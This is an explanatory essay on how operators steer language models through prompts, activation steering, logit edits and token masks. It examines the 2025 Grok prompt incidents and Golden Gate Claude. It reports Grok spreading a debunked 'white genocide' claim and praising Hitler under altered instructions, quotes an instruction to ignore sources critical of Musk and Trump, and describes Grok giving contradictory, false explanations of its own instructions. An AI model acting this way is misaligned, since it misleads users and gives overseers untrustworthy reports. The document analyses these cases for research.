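# Prompts, activation steering, logit edits and token masks: how much of a language model's text remains its own

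## Four places to intervene, and five questions about whose text results

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models. The operator is whoever deploys a model, whether the company that trained it or a business that rents it, and chooses its instructions and technical settings. Without retraining the model, the operator can influence its text at four places: the instructions it receives, the intermediate numbers it computes, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, and the set of tokens it can choose from.

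All four interventions can produce the same sentence, but they may differ in how much of it comes from the model. To judge that, we need to explain how a model produces a single word and what it would mean for that word to be the model's own.

### From text to one token

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as one that assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far. They then clarify that the units are really tokens. In English, most tokens are roughly words. Tokenizers split German words into more pieces. The twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, comes to 27 tokens.

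The software first splits the text into tokens and converts each one to a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the list at every position using weights fixed by training. A layer can also draw on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. The intermediate lists are called activations. In its course material, the Bau Lab at Northeastern University defines an activation vector, usually written h, as the state of the network at one layer and one position.

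After the last layer, one more matrix converts the activation at the final position into logits. These are raw scores, one for each entry in the vocabulary, as Yoder (2025) explains in a set of lecture slides. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

Here v is the token in question, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

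The software then uses a random number to draw a token according to the probabilities, and adds that token to the input for the next round. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If "all" is drawn, the computation runs again on the longer text, and the probability of "the" is now 0.77. So a model's text always depends partly on its own earlier draws.

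Operators can also adjust how the model samples each token. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, lists the common settings: always taking the most likely token, sharpening or flattening the distribution ("temperature"), and sampling only from the most probable tokens.

One invented distribution will serve for all four interventions. After the words "My favourite colour is", a model gives these probabilities:

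| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.60 |
| green | 0.25 |
| red | 0.10 |
| other words | 0.05 |

The logit for "blue" is about 1.8 higher than the logit for "red", since ln(0.60/0.10) ≈ 1.79. The operator wants "red". The model produces "red" one time in ten without any intervention, so a single "red" does not show that anyone intervened.

### What the operator can change, and what still runs afterwards

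The operator can write "You love the colour red" into the system prompt, the input text that comes before the conversation. The instruction changes which words are likely to follow through ordinary next-token prediction, and training on many examples of instructions and answers strengthens the effect. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares ways of controlling models, represents this as replacing the context x with a prompted context. Every layer then runs as usual, over more text. The prompt affects the computation repeatedly, because each later layer can use the activations at the prompt's positions.

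Activation steering leaves the text alone and changes h. At some chosen layer the operator's software adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength λ:

h → h + λv

A common way to compute v is to run the model on many texts whose speaker loves red and on matched texts without that preference, subtract the activations pair by pair, and take the mean. The layers below the chosen one have already run at that position, so adding v doesn't affect them there. The layers above it, the final matrix, the softmax and the draw all work from the altered numbers. For small λ, the logits change roughly in proportion to λ. Cai and colleagues prove, for smooth functions, that the error of this straight-line approximation grows at most with the square of λ. This error is one reason why a large λ can have effects that don't show up at a small one.

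A prompt and a steering vector differ less than this description suggests. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering that acts strongly on some tokens and barely affects others.

A logit edit comes later still. The model has finished its layers and has its scores; the software then adds a vector b with one entry per token:

z → z + b

For the colour example, b is positive at "red" and zero everywhere else. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this for reading level, politeness and toxicity. The method counts tokens in a labelled collection to find those typical of, say, polite text. At each step, it adds the same constant to the logits of the most typical tokens among those the model already rates highly. No layer runs after the edit, only softmax and sampling.

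The token mask sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If the mask allows only "red", the output is "red" whatever the layers have computed. Programmers mostly use masks to keep generated code within a grammar. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that prompting and reweighting only change how probable a continuation is, while a mask removes it from the possible outputs. They state that their guarantees cover what the decoder can emit, not the model's preferences.

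| Intervention | What changes | What still runs for the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the input text | all layers, softmax, draw |
| Activation steering | h becomes h + λv at one layer or several | the layers above, softmax, draw |
| Logit edit | z becomes z + b | softmax, draw |
| Token mask | disallowed tokens get probability zero, the rest grow in proportion | draw |

The table covers a single token, so the right-hand column, which gets shorter from top to bottom, doesn't show how much of a whole text is the model's own. If a mask forces the token "red", that token joins the input, and every layer processes it when the model computes the next one. Nothing in the token marks it as forced, but activations from the previous step, which favoured "blue", may still be available to later layers. Experiments are needed to show what the model does with a word it would probably not have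 produced.

### Whether a model can have text of its own

Some philosophers would stop the inquiry here because they think a model's share of any text is zero. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Keshet reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from responsibility. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people read it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's output. On this account, drawing a token at random from a distribution is not an act of authorship because it doesn't involve endorsing the token.

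If the model is a mere tool, the author must be somebody else. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which examines what happens to legal authorship when software drafts the text, considers the idea that the person using the model could supply the intention. On this view, a person who uses a model to gather and prepare the material for a law is still the law's author.

That answer fits legal drafting, where a human adopts the material and signs it. It fits less well where nobody had the words in mind. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) raises this difficulty about a set of philosophical conversations with language models: if the words are not the models' own, it is unclear whose they are, since a web search found no earlier use of many of the more striking phrases. This counts somewhat against the tool view, but less than it seems to. Even if no earlier writer composed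 a phrase, the model may not have composed it in any rich sense either, since shuffling cards also produces orders that nobody has seen before.

The premise that meaning needs intention is also open to challenge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Grindrod, who builds on Ruth Millikan's theory of language. In that theory, a word is about something when it does its job through a mapping between the word and the world. Grindrod thinks that models exploit such a mapping, so their words would be about things even if nobody intended them. The overview replies that this would still leave open whether a model performs the mapping intentionally, and it finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people ascribe to them, so a text could have meaning and still lack an author.

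At the other end, some philosophers think that models may have beliefs and aims in the full sense, in which case a sentence could be a model's own much as it is a person's. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that ordinary talk of what a model knows or wants gives a real reason to credit it with such states, though other evidence could defeat it, and urges far more caution about consciousness. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They think that models' behaviour in games suggests planning, but that the data are not decisive.

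Researchers also disagree about what the believer would be. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the idea that the characters models simulate could have minds. They are responding to Jonathan Birch's objection that several models may help produce one character in a single conversation, which leaves no single continuous mind that the character could be.

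A functional sense of "own" lies between these positions. A text is the model's own, in this sense, to the degree that it comes from dispositions the model shows reliably when nobody intervenes. This is similar to Chalmers's proposal, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, to speak of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense as that of a believer, which leaves open whether it really believes anything.

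The drawback is that very simple programs would also have such states. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by simple text substitution, would quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon thinks philosophers must eventually settle whether a model has the quasi-state or the real one.

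Perhaps they must, if the aim is to assign credit and blame. Comparing interventions requires only a tendency that exists before anyone intervenes and a way to tell how much of it survives. The 0.60 for blue is such a tendency if it holds across runs and rewordings. If it flips whenever someone rephrases the sentence, the model has little of its own here for an intervention to displace. The comparison doesn't require settling whether the model is a tool or has a mind. Someone who considers it a tool can take "the model's own" to mean "what the system does when left alone", and someone who believes in machine minds can read the same results as evidence about a mind.

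### Five questions to put to every case

The following list is this reference's own device. No source proposes it, though each question has a philosophical idea behind it.

1. Does the model interpret the intervention, so that it could refuse it or read it differently? The idea is uptake, the philosophers' word for a hearer's grasp of what a speaker is trying to do.
2. How far does the output depart from the baseline, the distribution that counts as the model's own? This rests on the counterfactual view of causes, on which an influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.
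3. Does the model reason from the change, or does the change only push it to an answer? Philosophers of action call the relevant capacity reasons-responsiveness.
4. Can the model notice the effect and correct it? Here the idea is control over one's own conduct.
5. Does the model attribute the result to itself? The idea is ownership: an agent takes some of its doings as its own and disowns others.

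Keshet's account of free action, which cites philosophers such as John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza, David Velleman and Michael Bratman, includes conditions of reasons-responsiveness, control and ownership. Keshet uses them to distinguish a person who deceives somebody on purpose, who is open to blame, from a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, who normally is not, because the movement expresses no commitment that the person could defend or take back. Keshet concludes that language models meet none of these conditions. The questions above use the conditions without adopting that conclusion, and concern only what can be observed in a model's behaviour or activations.

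Departure from the baseline is the one item with a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Let P be the baseline distribution and Q the distribution under the intervention. Then

D(Q‖P) = Σᵥ Q(v) · log₂( Q(v) / P(v) )

The result is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the baseline gives two words a probability of 0.5 each. An intervention that makes one of them certain has a departure of 1 bit, and one that shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1 has a departure of about 0.53 bits. The order of Q and P matters because, if they were swapped, any mask that removes a word the model might have used would score infinity, making it impossible to compare masks with one another. The departure for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts that the altered model would produce.

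This puts prompts, vectors, edits and masks on a common scale. Cai and colleagues point out that methods working in different spaces can be compared through the output distributions they induce. Their reference is the base model's output distribution under its fixed sampling settings. Other references are possible, and the number depends on which one is used.

However, the measure doesn't distinguish between ways of changing the distribution. If a sentence in the system prompt and a number added to one logit produce exactly the same distribution over the next word, their departure at that word is identical. Yet the model could have responded to the sentence with "You'd like me to say red, but I prefer blue", while the logit edit contains no request for it to respond to.

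Later text may also reveal a difference. If the model reasons from a liking for red, it should also lean towards red when asked to pick a car or paint a room, and any explanation it gives should fit the choice. If the intervention only pushes the word "red" in one place, the model still chooses blue everywhere else. Any correction would be visible in the text, for example as "red, or rather blue". None of the four interventions rules out such a correction at later tokens unless the operator keeps intervening there, because the layers run again over every word already in place.

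Self-attribution is the hardest of the five to test. An experimenter can ask the model whether it meant to say "red", but the reply is more text from the same system, and a steering vector that produced the word may still be active when the model answers. A "yes" is evidence only if it varies with what happened inside the model. The model should say "yes" more often when its activations before the word already favoured "red" than when they favoured "blue" and someone else inserted "red".

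## Prompts: the 2025 changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. On Musk's social network X, it has an account that replies publicly to users who tag it. Twice in 2025, the account posted things that xAI later disowned, and both times the company blamed the instructions Grok had been given. If that is right, the posts came from the same network given different instructions.

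A smaller incident in February shows how outsiders can learn what is in a model's prompt. xAI left Grok's system prompt open for anyone to see, and X users found the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" in it. The wording of the instruction was therefore never in doubt, unlike in May. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change, said an employee had made it without asking anyone, and said the company had reverted it.

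### May: one subject in every reply

Someone changed the Grok account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, 2025, according to a statement that xAI posted on Thursday night and Gizmodo quotes. xAI called the change unauthorised and wrote that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to answer questions about baseball or video games and then turn to "white genocide", the claim that somebody is trying to exterminate white South Africans, especially farmers. A South African court has rejected the claim. xAI did not say when the episode ended, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that it ended within a few hours and that someone then deleted many of the replies.

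While Grok was still behaving this way, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a paragraph about attacks on white farmers, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). Chatbot replies usually vary, but these kept making nearly the same points, so she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer.

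The departure from the baseline was large. The baseline here is Grok with its usual instructions, since that is what users had been talking to. If Grok would have raised South Africa in one of every 10,000 replies about dog shows under its earlier prompt (an invented figure), a prompt that makes it always raise the subject moves the distribution of replies by at least log₂(10,000) ≈ 13 bits, not counting differences in wording.

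Grok's replies varied too much to be stored text, so "hard-coded" goes too far. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) describes a user who asked for a message from Pope Leo XIV "in Fortnite terms", after the video game. Grok advised readers to drop their weapons and build a base together before turning to South Africa. The same reply mentioned that courts dismiss "white genocide" as a myth. Another, about HBO's changes of name, ended in scepticism towards "both narratives". If Grok was instructed to treat the claim as true, it followed the instruction in raising the subject but largely failed to endorse the claim.

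Grok's doubtful tone may have been only partly resistance. The instructions that xAI published on the Thursday included "You are extremely skeptical", so Grok may have sounded doubtful because it was following a different line. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), the AI researcher Mark Riedl says that models react unpredictably when hidden instructions conflict.

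Grok may also have extended the scepticism to a subject nobody had in mind. On May 15 it cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated the number for political reasons. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) treats this as a possible side effect of a general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts. That is a guess, but a plausible one, because the model has to work out how a general instruction applies to each case.

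### What Grok told users about the instruction

When asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation, Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about him and then added, without being asked about its instructions, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". Thompson quotes the reply in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (2025). xAI's later statement is broadly consistent with this claim, but the company never confirmed the wording. The "temporary system prompt" that circulated on X was also Grok's own account of its instructions.

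The system prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can repeat it just as it can repeat the user's question. A disclosure of this kind therefore requires no insight into the model's workings, but it does require the model to represent the text as an instruction from somebody, which is uptake in a fairly plain sense.

Grok's later explanations were much worse. It told Fortune's reporters that its creators had given it an instruction that "conflicted with my core design". It told Mediaite, for *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'*, that a fine-tuning update (a round of further training) had given the topic too much weight. eWeek repeats an exchange with the broadcaster CNBC in which Grok denied that anyone had programmed it to discuss the subject at all. These accounts can't all be true. After xAI restored the old prompt, Grok had no instruction left to quote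 and could only construct an explanation from text it found or by generating something plausible. Its answer to Fortune matches xAI's statement best, but it too may have come from posts on X about the incident.

So a model can reliably disclose a prompt only while it can read the prompt. Whether it can distance itself from one is less clear. In exchanges that CNBC described, users complained that Grok was off topic, and Grok apologised and went straight back to South Africa. It could recognise the fault without correcting it, at least while the instruction stayed at the start of every conversation. The apology is weak evidence, since chatbots readily apologise to users who complain. Grok's description of the instruction as alien to a "core design" is somewhat better evidence, because it contrasts the operator's text with a disposition that Grok showed in other replies.

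### July: two sets of instructions

The July episode involved two different changes to the prompt, and news reports often ran them together.

xAI published one of them. The wording, as *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* gives it, told Grok not to avoid claims that are "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". Reports disagree on the day. Fortune (2025) puts the change on Monday, July 7, while Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) puts it on the weekend before. xAI removed the line on Tuesday, July 8.

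The other change became public only when xAI apologised on Saturday, July 12. The company wrote that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had added a set of outdated instructions to the Grok account's prompt. xAI disabled the account's replies at 3:13 p.m. the next day, which is consistent with its statement that the fault lasted 16 hours. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, lists the lines that xAI held responsible. They were instructions to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that he looked for the line about giving offence in xAI's published prompt history and did not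 find it, so outsiders have only xAI's word that the line was in Grok's prompt.

During those hours, a user asked which 20th-century leader could best deal with anti-white hatred. "Adolf Hitler, no doubt," Grok replied. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the game *Wolfenstein 3D*. When The Forward asked the same question on Wednesday morning, Grok suggested Nelson Mandela.

### "Independent of the underlying language model"

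xAI wrote that the cause was independent of the language model that powers the account. One can take this to mean that nobody had altered the model, which may well be true. Or one can take it to mean that the model made no difference to what appeared, so that the authors of the posts were the instructions and the users. Only the weaker claim has much support.

xAI's evidence for it is of a sensible kind. The company said that no other service running on its models had the problem, and users could go on talking to Grok privately while the public account was frozen. It also ran ablations, according to the passage that Willison (2025) reproduces: engineers take out one part of a system at a time and see whether the fault remains. This is how they arrived at the three lines. xAI gave no figures, but suppose the tests were sound. They still varied the instructions and kept the model fixed, and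 a test that keeps something fixed can't show that it is irrelevant.

An invented example makes the gap visible. The entries are hateful replies per 1,000, on the same threads:

| | Usual instructions | July instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0 | 50 |
| Another company's model | 0 | 0 |

Restoring the usual instructions removes all 50 replies, and so does replacing the model. By the counterfactual test, each accounts for the whole effect. The two shares add up to 200 per cent, so the effect cannot be divided into separate shares. xAI's ablations fill in the top row. "Independent of the model" would be a fair description only if the bottom right-hand cell were also close to 50.

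No published test appears to have given another company's model the three lines and the same threads. The closest tests were on Grok itself. A CNN correspondent told Grok 4, the version released on July 9, to adopt a white nationalist tone, and it produced antisemitic advice. CNN repeated the experiment over several days, and by the Sunday Grok no longer responded that way, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*. The New York Times asked Grok political questions as xAI's instructions changed. The Decoder reports that by July 11 the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

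The wording of the three lines is the first evidence against the stronger claim, because none of them mentions Jews or Hitler. Instructions to be blunt and match the tone of a thread don't by themselves explain why a model would praise Hitler. Users' posts explain some of it, but The Decoder notes that observers also found antisemitic replies without clear prompting from a user. The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified", in remarks that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprints.

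The timing also doesn't fully fit xAI's explanation. The Forward found Grok blaming "Jewish executives" on Sunday, July 6, more than a day before the update that xAI says caused the trouble. Grok also posted replies with antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood before xAI published its new prompt. Something else must have contributed to these replies, such as an earlier prompt, the posts Grok had retrieved or its training.

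Musk's own explanation doesn't help the company's case. He wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on*, and excessive compliance is a disposition of the model. xAI's first public response had also promised to update the model "where training could be improved". When the company removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's prompt, a similar permission stayed in Grok 4's, according to The Decoder. If that was deliberate, xAI expected similar wording to have different effects in different models.

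The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives a reasonable account of how training could matter here. Goedecke describes a system prompt as narrowing the range of personalities that a model has learned in training, and cites a model that began to praise Nazis after its trainers fed it thousands of examples of insecure code. Training may link traits without anyone intending it, so a request for an irreverent character could bring out worse traits too. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, also thinks that a badly phrased prompt and the training data both played a part. Neither writer had access to the model, so this remains a hypothesis, but it explains the leap from rudeness to Hitler, which xAI's account doesn't.

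### What developers tell models to do with an operator's instructions

The same three lines might have met a refusal elsewhere, or a milder reading. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on the matter.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic compares an operator to an employer whom a new employee trusts, though not unconditionally. Claude should follow an odd or restrictive instruction without being given a reason, provided that a legitimate business could plausibly have one. Anthropic's example is an airline that forbids its customer-service assistant to discuss the weather. An employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets, and Claude should refuse some instructions whatever the stated reason. OpenAI's Model Spec reaches a similar result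 by ranking instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer (its word for the operator), then those of the user, and the higher-ranked instruction prevails in a conflict.

Both companies let a model keep an operator's prompt confidential, but they don't let it lie to the user about it. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. In its published July prompt, xAI told Grok never to mention its instructions "unless directly asked". The disclosure in the reply about Kennedy would have broken that rule.

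Applied to May, these rules give a clear answer. An operator that wants a model to present a debunked claim as fact is asking it to mislead users, and a model that kept to either company's rules would not assert the claim. July is harder, and more interesting. A business could easily want a chatbot that is blunt, engaging and in tune with the conversation. A model under Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules should probably follow all three lines in most threads, and stop matching the tone when the tone is a Nazi's. Nothing in the lines marks where that point is. The model has to find it, and Grok did not. (Published rules describe what a company wants from its models, of course, and are no guarantee that another model would have found it.)

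### Two contributors

Both the operator and the model therefore contribute to a prompted text. The operator supplies a subject, a manner or a permission, which is why the text differs from the baseline. The model interprets the instruction, including how widely it applies and what overrides it, and supplies the facts and the wording.

How much the operator and the model each contribute varies a great deal, even among prompt changes. In May the operator set the subject, and Grok supplied the Fortnite joke, the court ruling and the hedges. In July the operator asked for a manner, users provoked Grok, and Grok supplied the references to Hitler. Grok's contribution was arguably larger in July, although xAI said the model was not involved in that case.

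A model trained to follow instructions can still add something of its own when it follows them. Unlike a printer, it can write on the assigned subject but hedge on the verdict, or disclose partway through what it was told to write. Its compliance is also evidence about the model if it would have refused other instructions, or if another model would have refused these. Separating the model's contribution from that of its instructions matters less for blame, because xAI both trained Grok and wrote its instructions, so the cause lies within the company either way.

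Published prompts are also only part of the input. Tests in April 2025 found that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, though according to xAI the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment of output probabilities. In thezvi's *No, Grok, No*, a user suggests that Grok's partisan answers came from the documents its software retrieved, since the published prompts had stayed the same. Retrieved text enters the model's input much as instructions do, and whoever chooses it also contributes to what the model writes.

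xAI has tried to settle by instruction which of this text belongs to Grok. The prompts it released in May, which *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* covers, told Grok that search results "are NOT your beliefs". Grok's own attributions have been looser. After the July posts it ascribed them to an "earlier model iteration", PolitiFact found, and so put the fault in the model just as xAI was putting it in the prompt.

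When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a contentious subject, it first searched for Musk's views, although nothing in its published prompt told it to. It did not do this when asked about the best type of mango. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, so it looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. This deference was the model's own in the functional sense, since it appeared reliably without any instruction. xAI responded by adding the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" to the prompt (Willison, 2025).

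## Activation steering: Golden Gate Claude and models that correct themselves

Each change xAI made to Grok's prompt left text in the input that Grok could quote, interpret too broadly or ignore. In May 2024, Anthropic changed a chatbot's behaviour without adding any text to its input. For 24 hours, anyone could talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. It suggested spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog. Anthropic reported that when people asked what it imagined it looked like, it would usually say the bridge.

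Golden Gate Claude, which was based on a model from March 2024, is still an unusually clear public case of activation steering. It left open whether a steered model can tell that something is wrong and whether it can do anything about it. Later experiments have taken up both questions.

### Finding the bridge and holding it on

Activations don't come with labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, worked from the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and fits in more concepts than the activations have numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly. To recover the directions, they trained a second, much simpler network on the activations at Claude's middle layer. This network is a sparse autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations h into a long list of feature activations:

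fᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ · h + aᵢ)

Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild h from that list:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and training sets all the w, a, b and d. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and the total size of the feature activations, which pushes most features to zero on any token. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to about a third of what the model computes there may lie outside the features.

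One of the 34 million features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and Greek. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It responded more weakly to other landmarks. Anthropic found nearby features for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, which may be why the steered model also talked so much about fog and the bay.

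*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the feature's name. By Anthropic's own scoring, the median passage on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge, so the name is like calling water "the drowning liquid". The objection is fair for ordinary use, but it matters less for the demonstration, which held the feature at a very high level. The critic accepts that the feature stands for the bridge at that level.

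The steering is a single substitution. While the model runs, software replaces the bridge feature's activation f(h) with a constant c, which changes the activations by

h → h + (c − f(h)) d

This has the form h + λv, where λ depends on how active the feature already is. According to a later edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), c was ten times the feature's maximum activation in one test, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. If that maximum were 5 (an invented figure), c would be 50, and the software would add 50d at a token where the feature is inactive and 45d at a token where it is already at its maximum. The layers below can't turn the feature down, because the software overwrites whatever value they produce. Only the layers above, or later tokens, can counteract the change.

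### What Anthropic said it was not

Anthropic described the method as a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The company contrasted it with three more familiar ways of getting a chatbot to talk about a bridge: asking it to play a part, using a system prompt to make it pretend, and fine-tuning it on extra examples, which would have produced a new network with new weights.

The first two contrasts bear directly on uptake. A model asked to play a bridge can accept the request, decline it or perform it badly, but Golden Gate Claude was given no request. The feature is normally strongly active when the text is about the bridge, so the clamp put the later layers into an exaggerated version of the state they would be in if every word were about it. That state contains nothing for the model to agree or disagree with. The contrast with fine-tuning concerns the baseline instead, because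 the clamp leaves Claude's weights unchanged and switching it off brings ordinary Claude back.

In a conversation that riceissa (2024) posted on 24 May as *golden gate claude, round 1*, the user's request conflicts with the clamp. The user asked why Claude kept mentioning the bridge. Claude denied that it had, saying it had only described views of it. The user then proposed a game in which Claude had to avoid mentioning San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. Claude accepted in a sentence that referred to "the iconic San Francisco bridge". When the user asked how it was doing, it talked about fog and the wind off the bay. In a later round, it placed itself on the Pacific coast, with the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. After the user pointed this out, Claude conceded that it couldn't resist and decided to embrace the subject.

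Claude restated the rule several times, which shows that it understood. Between accepting the game and losing the first round, it described the bridge but never named it. The user's rule therefore changed how Claude referred to the bridge but didn't keep the bridge out of the text.

Admitting a fault and then repeating it is not peculiar to steering, since Grok did the same over South Africa. But Grok had an instruction to quote as an explanation. Claude had none, and it told the user that it had decided to be whimsical, which nothing about the set-up supports. (This is one conversation with a playful user, who also kept naming the bridge. An unsteered model might slip in such a game too, though it is hard to imagine it slipping like this.)

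### How surgical the change was

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering on 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. It varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and bias. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general ability. Outside that range, its scores fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable.

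Inside the range, the features mostly did what their names suggest, but they also had other effects. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and measured age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the texts on which a feature is active don't reliably predict what steering it will do. Steering is "surgical" only in the size of its edit at one layer, so a reader who finds an odd opinion in a steered text can't assume that the operator intended it or that the model holds it.

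In these tests the steering acted on the user's question as well as the reply. If the demonstration worked the same way, the bridge feature was already clamped when Claude processed the rules of the no-bridge game.

A later attempt to reproduce the demonstration with the Eiffel Tower used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and needed a good deal of tuning. The best steering strength was about half the typical size of the layer's activations. With much weaker steering, the model didn't mention the tower, and much stronger steering made it produce strings of repeated letters. Clamping the feature worked better than adding a fixed vector, and steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once was barely better than steering one. A plain instruction to mention the tower worked better than any of these methods. The model also sometimes claimed to be the tower and then took it back.

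### Models that start again

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied retractions like that. They steered five open models towards irrelevant topics: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 (sizes are in billions of weights). The prompts were 38 everyday requests for explanations, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation.

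The topics had to be clearly unrelated to the prompt. For each prompt, the researchers excluded the 100 autoencoder features that were most active in the model's normal answer. Where features had labels, they also dropped the less concrete half, because a drift into Hawaiian tourism is easier to notice than a drift into diplomatic refusals. They picked features at random from the rest and added the chosen feature's direction to the activations at every token of the reply. Steering strength again mattered a great deal, so they set it separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 points out of 100. Without steering, the models averaged around 90.

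Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, graded the replies. It divided a reply into separate attempts only where the text explicitly started over, with a phrase like "wait, that's not right", and it scored each attempt for answering the question and avoiding the steered topic. A reply counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while the researchers steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a proper explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, losing points for an irrelevant mention of a law of optics.

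Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and recovered in 3.8%, or roughly 185 replies. The other four models each recovered in fewer than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. Four other marking models gave the same ranking. Vectors built from random Wikipedia articles, without an autoencoder, produced a similar rate of 3.6%.

The 3.8% could be too low a measure of how often models recover, because it leaves out any model that drifts back to the subject without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues tried to capture these silent recoveries with a looser marking scheme, but dropped it when human readers disagreed with its highest scores. The 3.8% could also be too high, because they chose the layer for Llama-3.3-70B partly for the clearer recoveries that steering there produced. With only one large model in the set, it is unclear whether size, architecture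 or training made the difference.

### Is a restart only a reaction to odd text?

A sceptic could say that none of this is resistance to steering. The model reads its own reply like any other text, and when a paragraph on body positions follows a question about probability, an apology is a likely continuation. On this view, the model would also apologise if someone else had written the paragraph.

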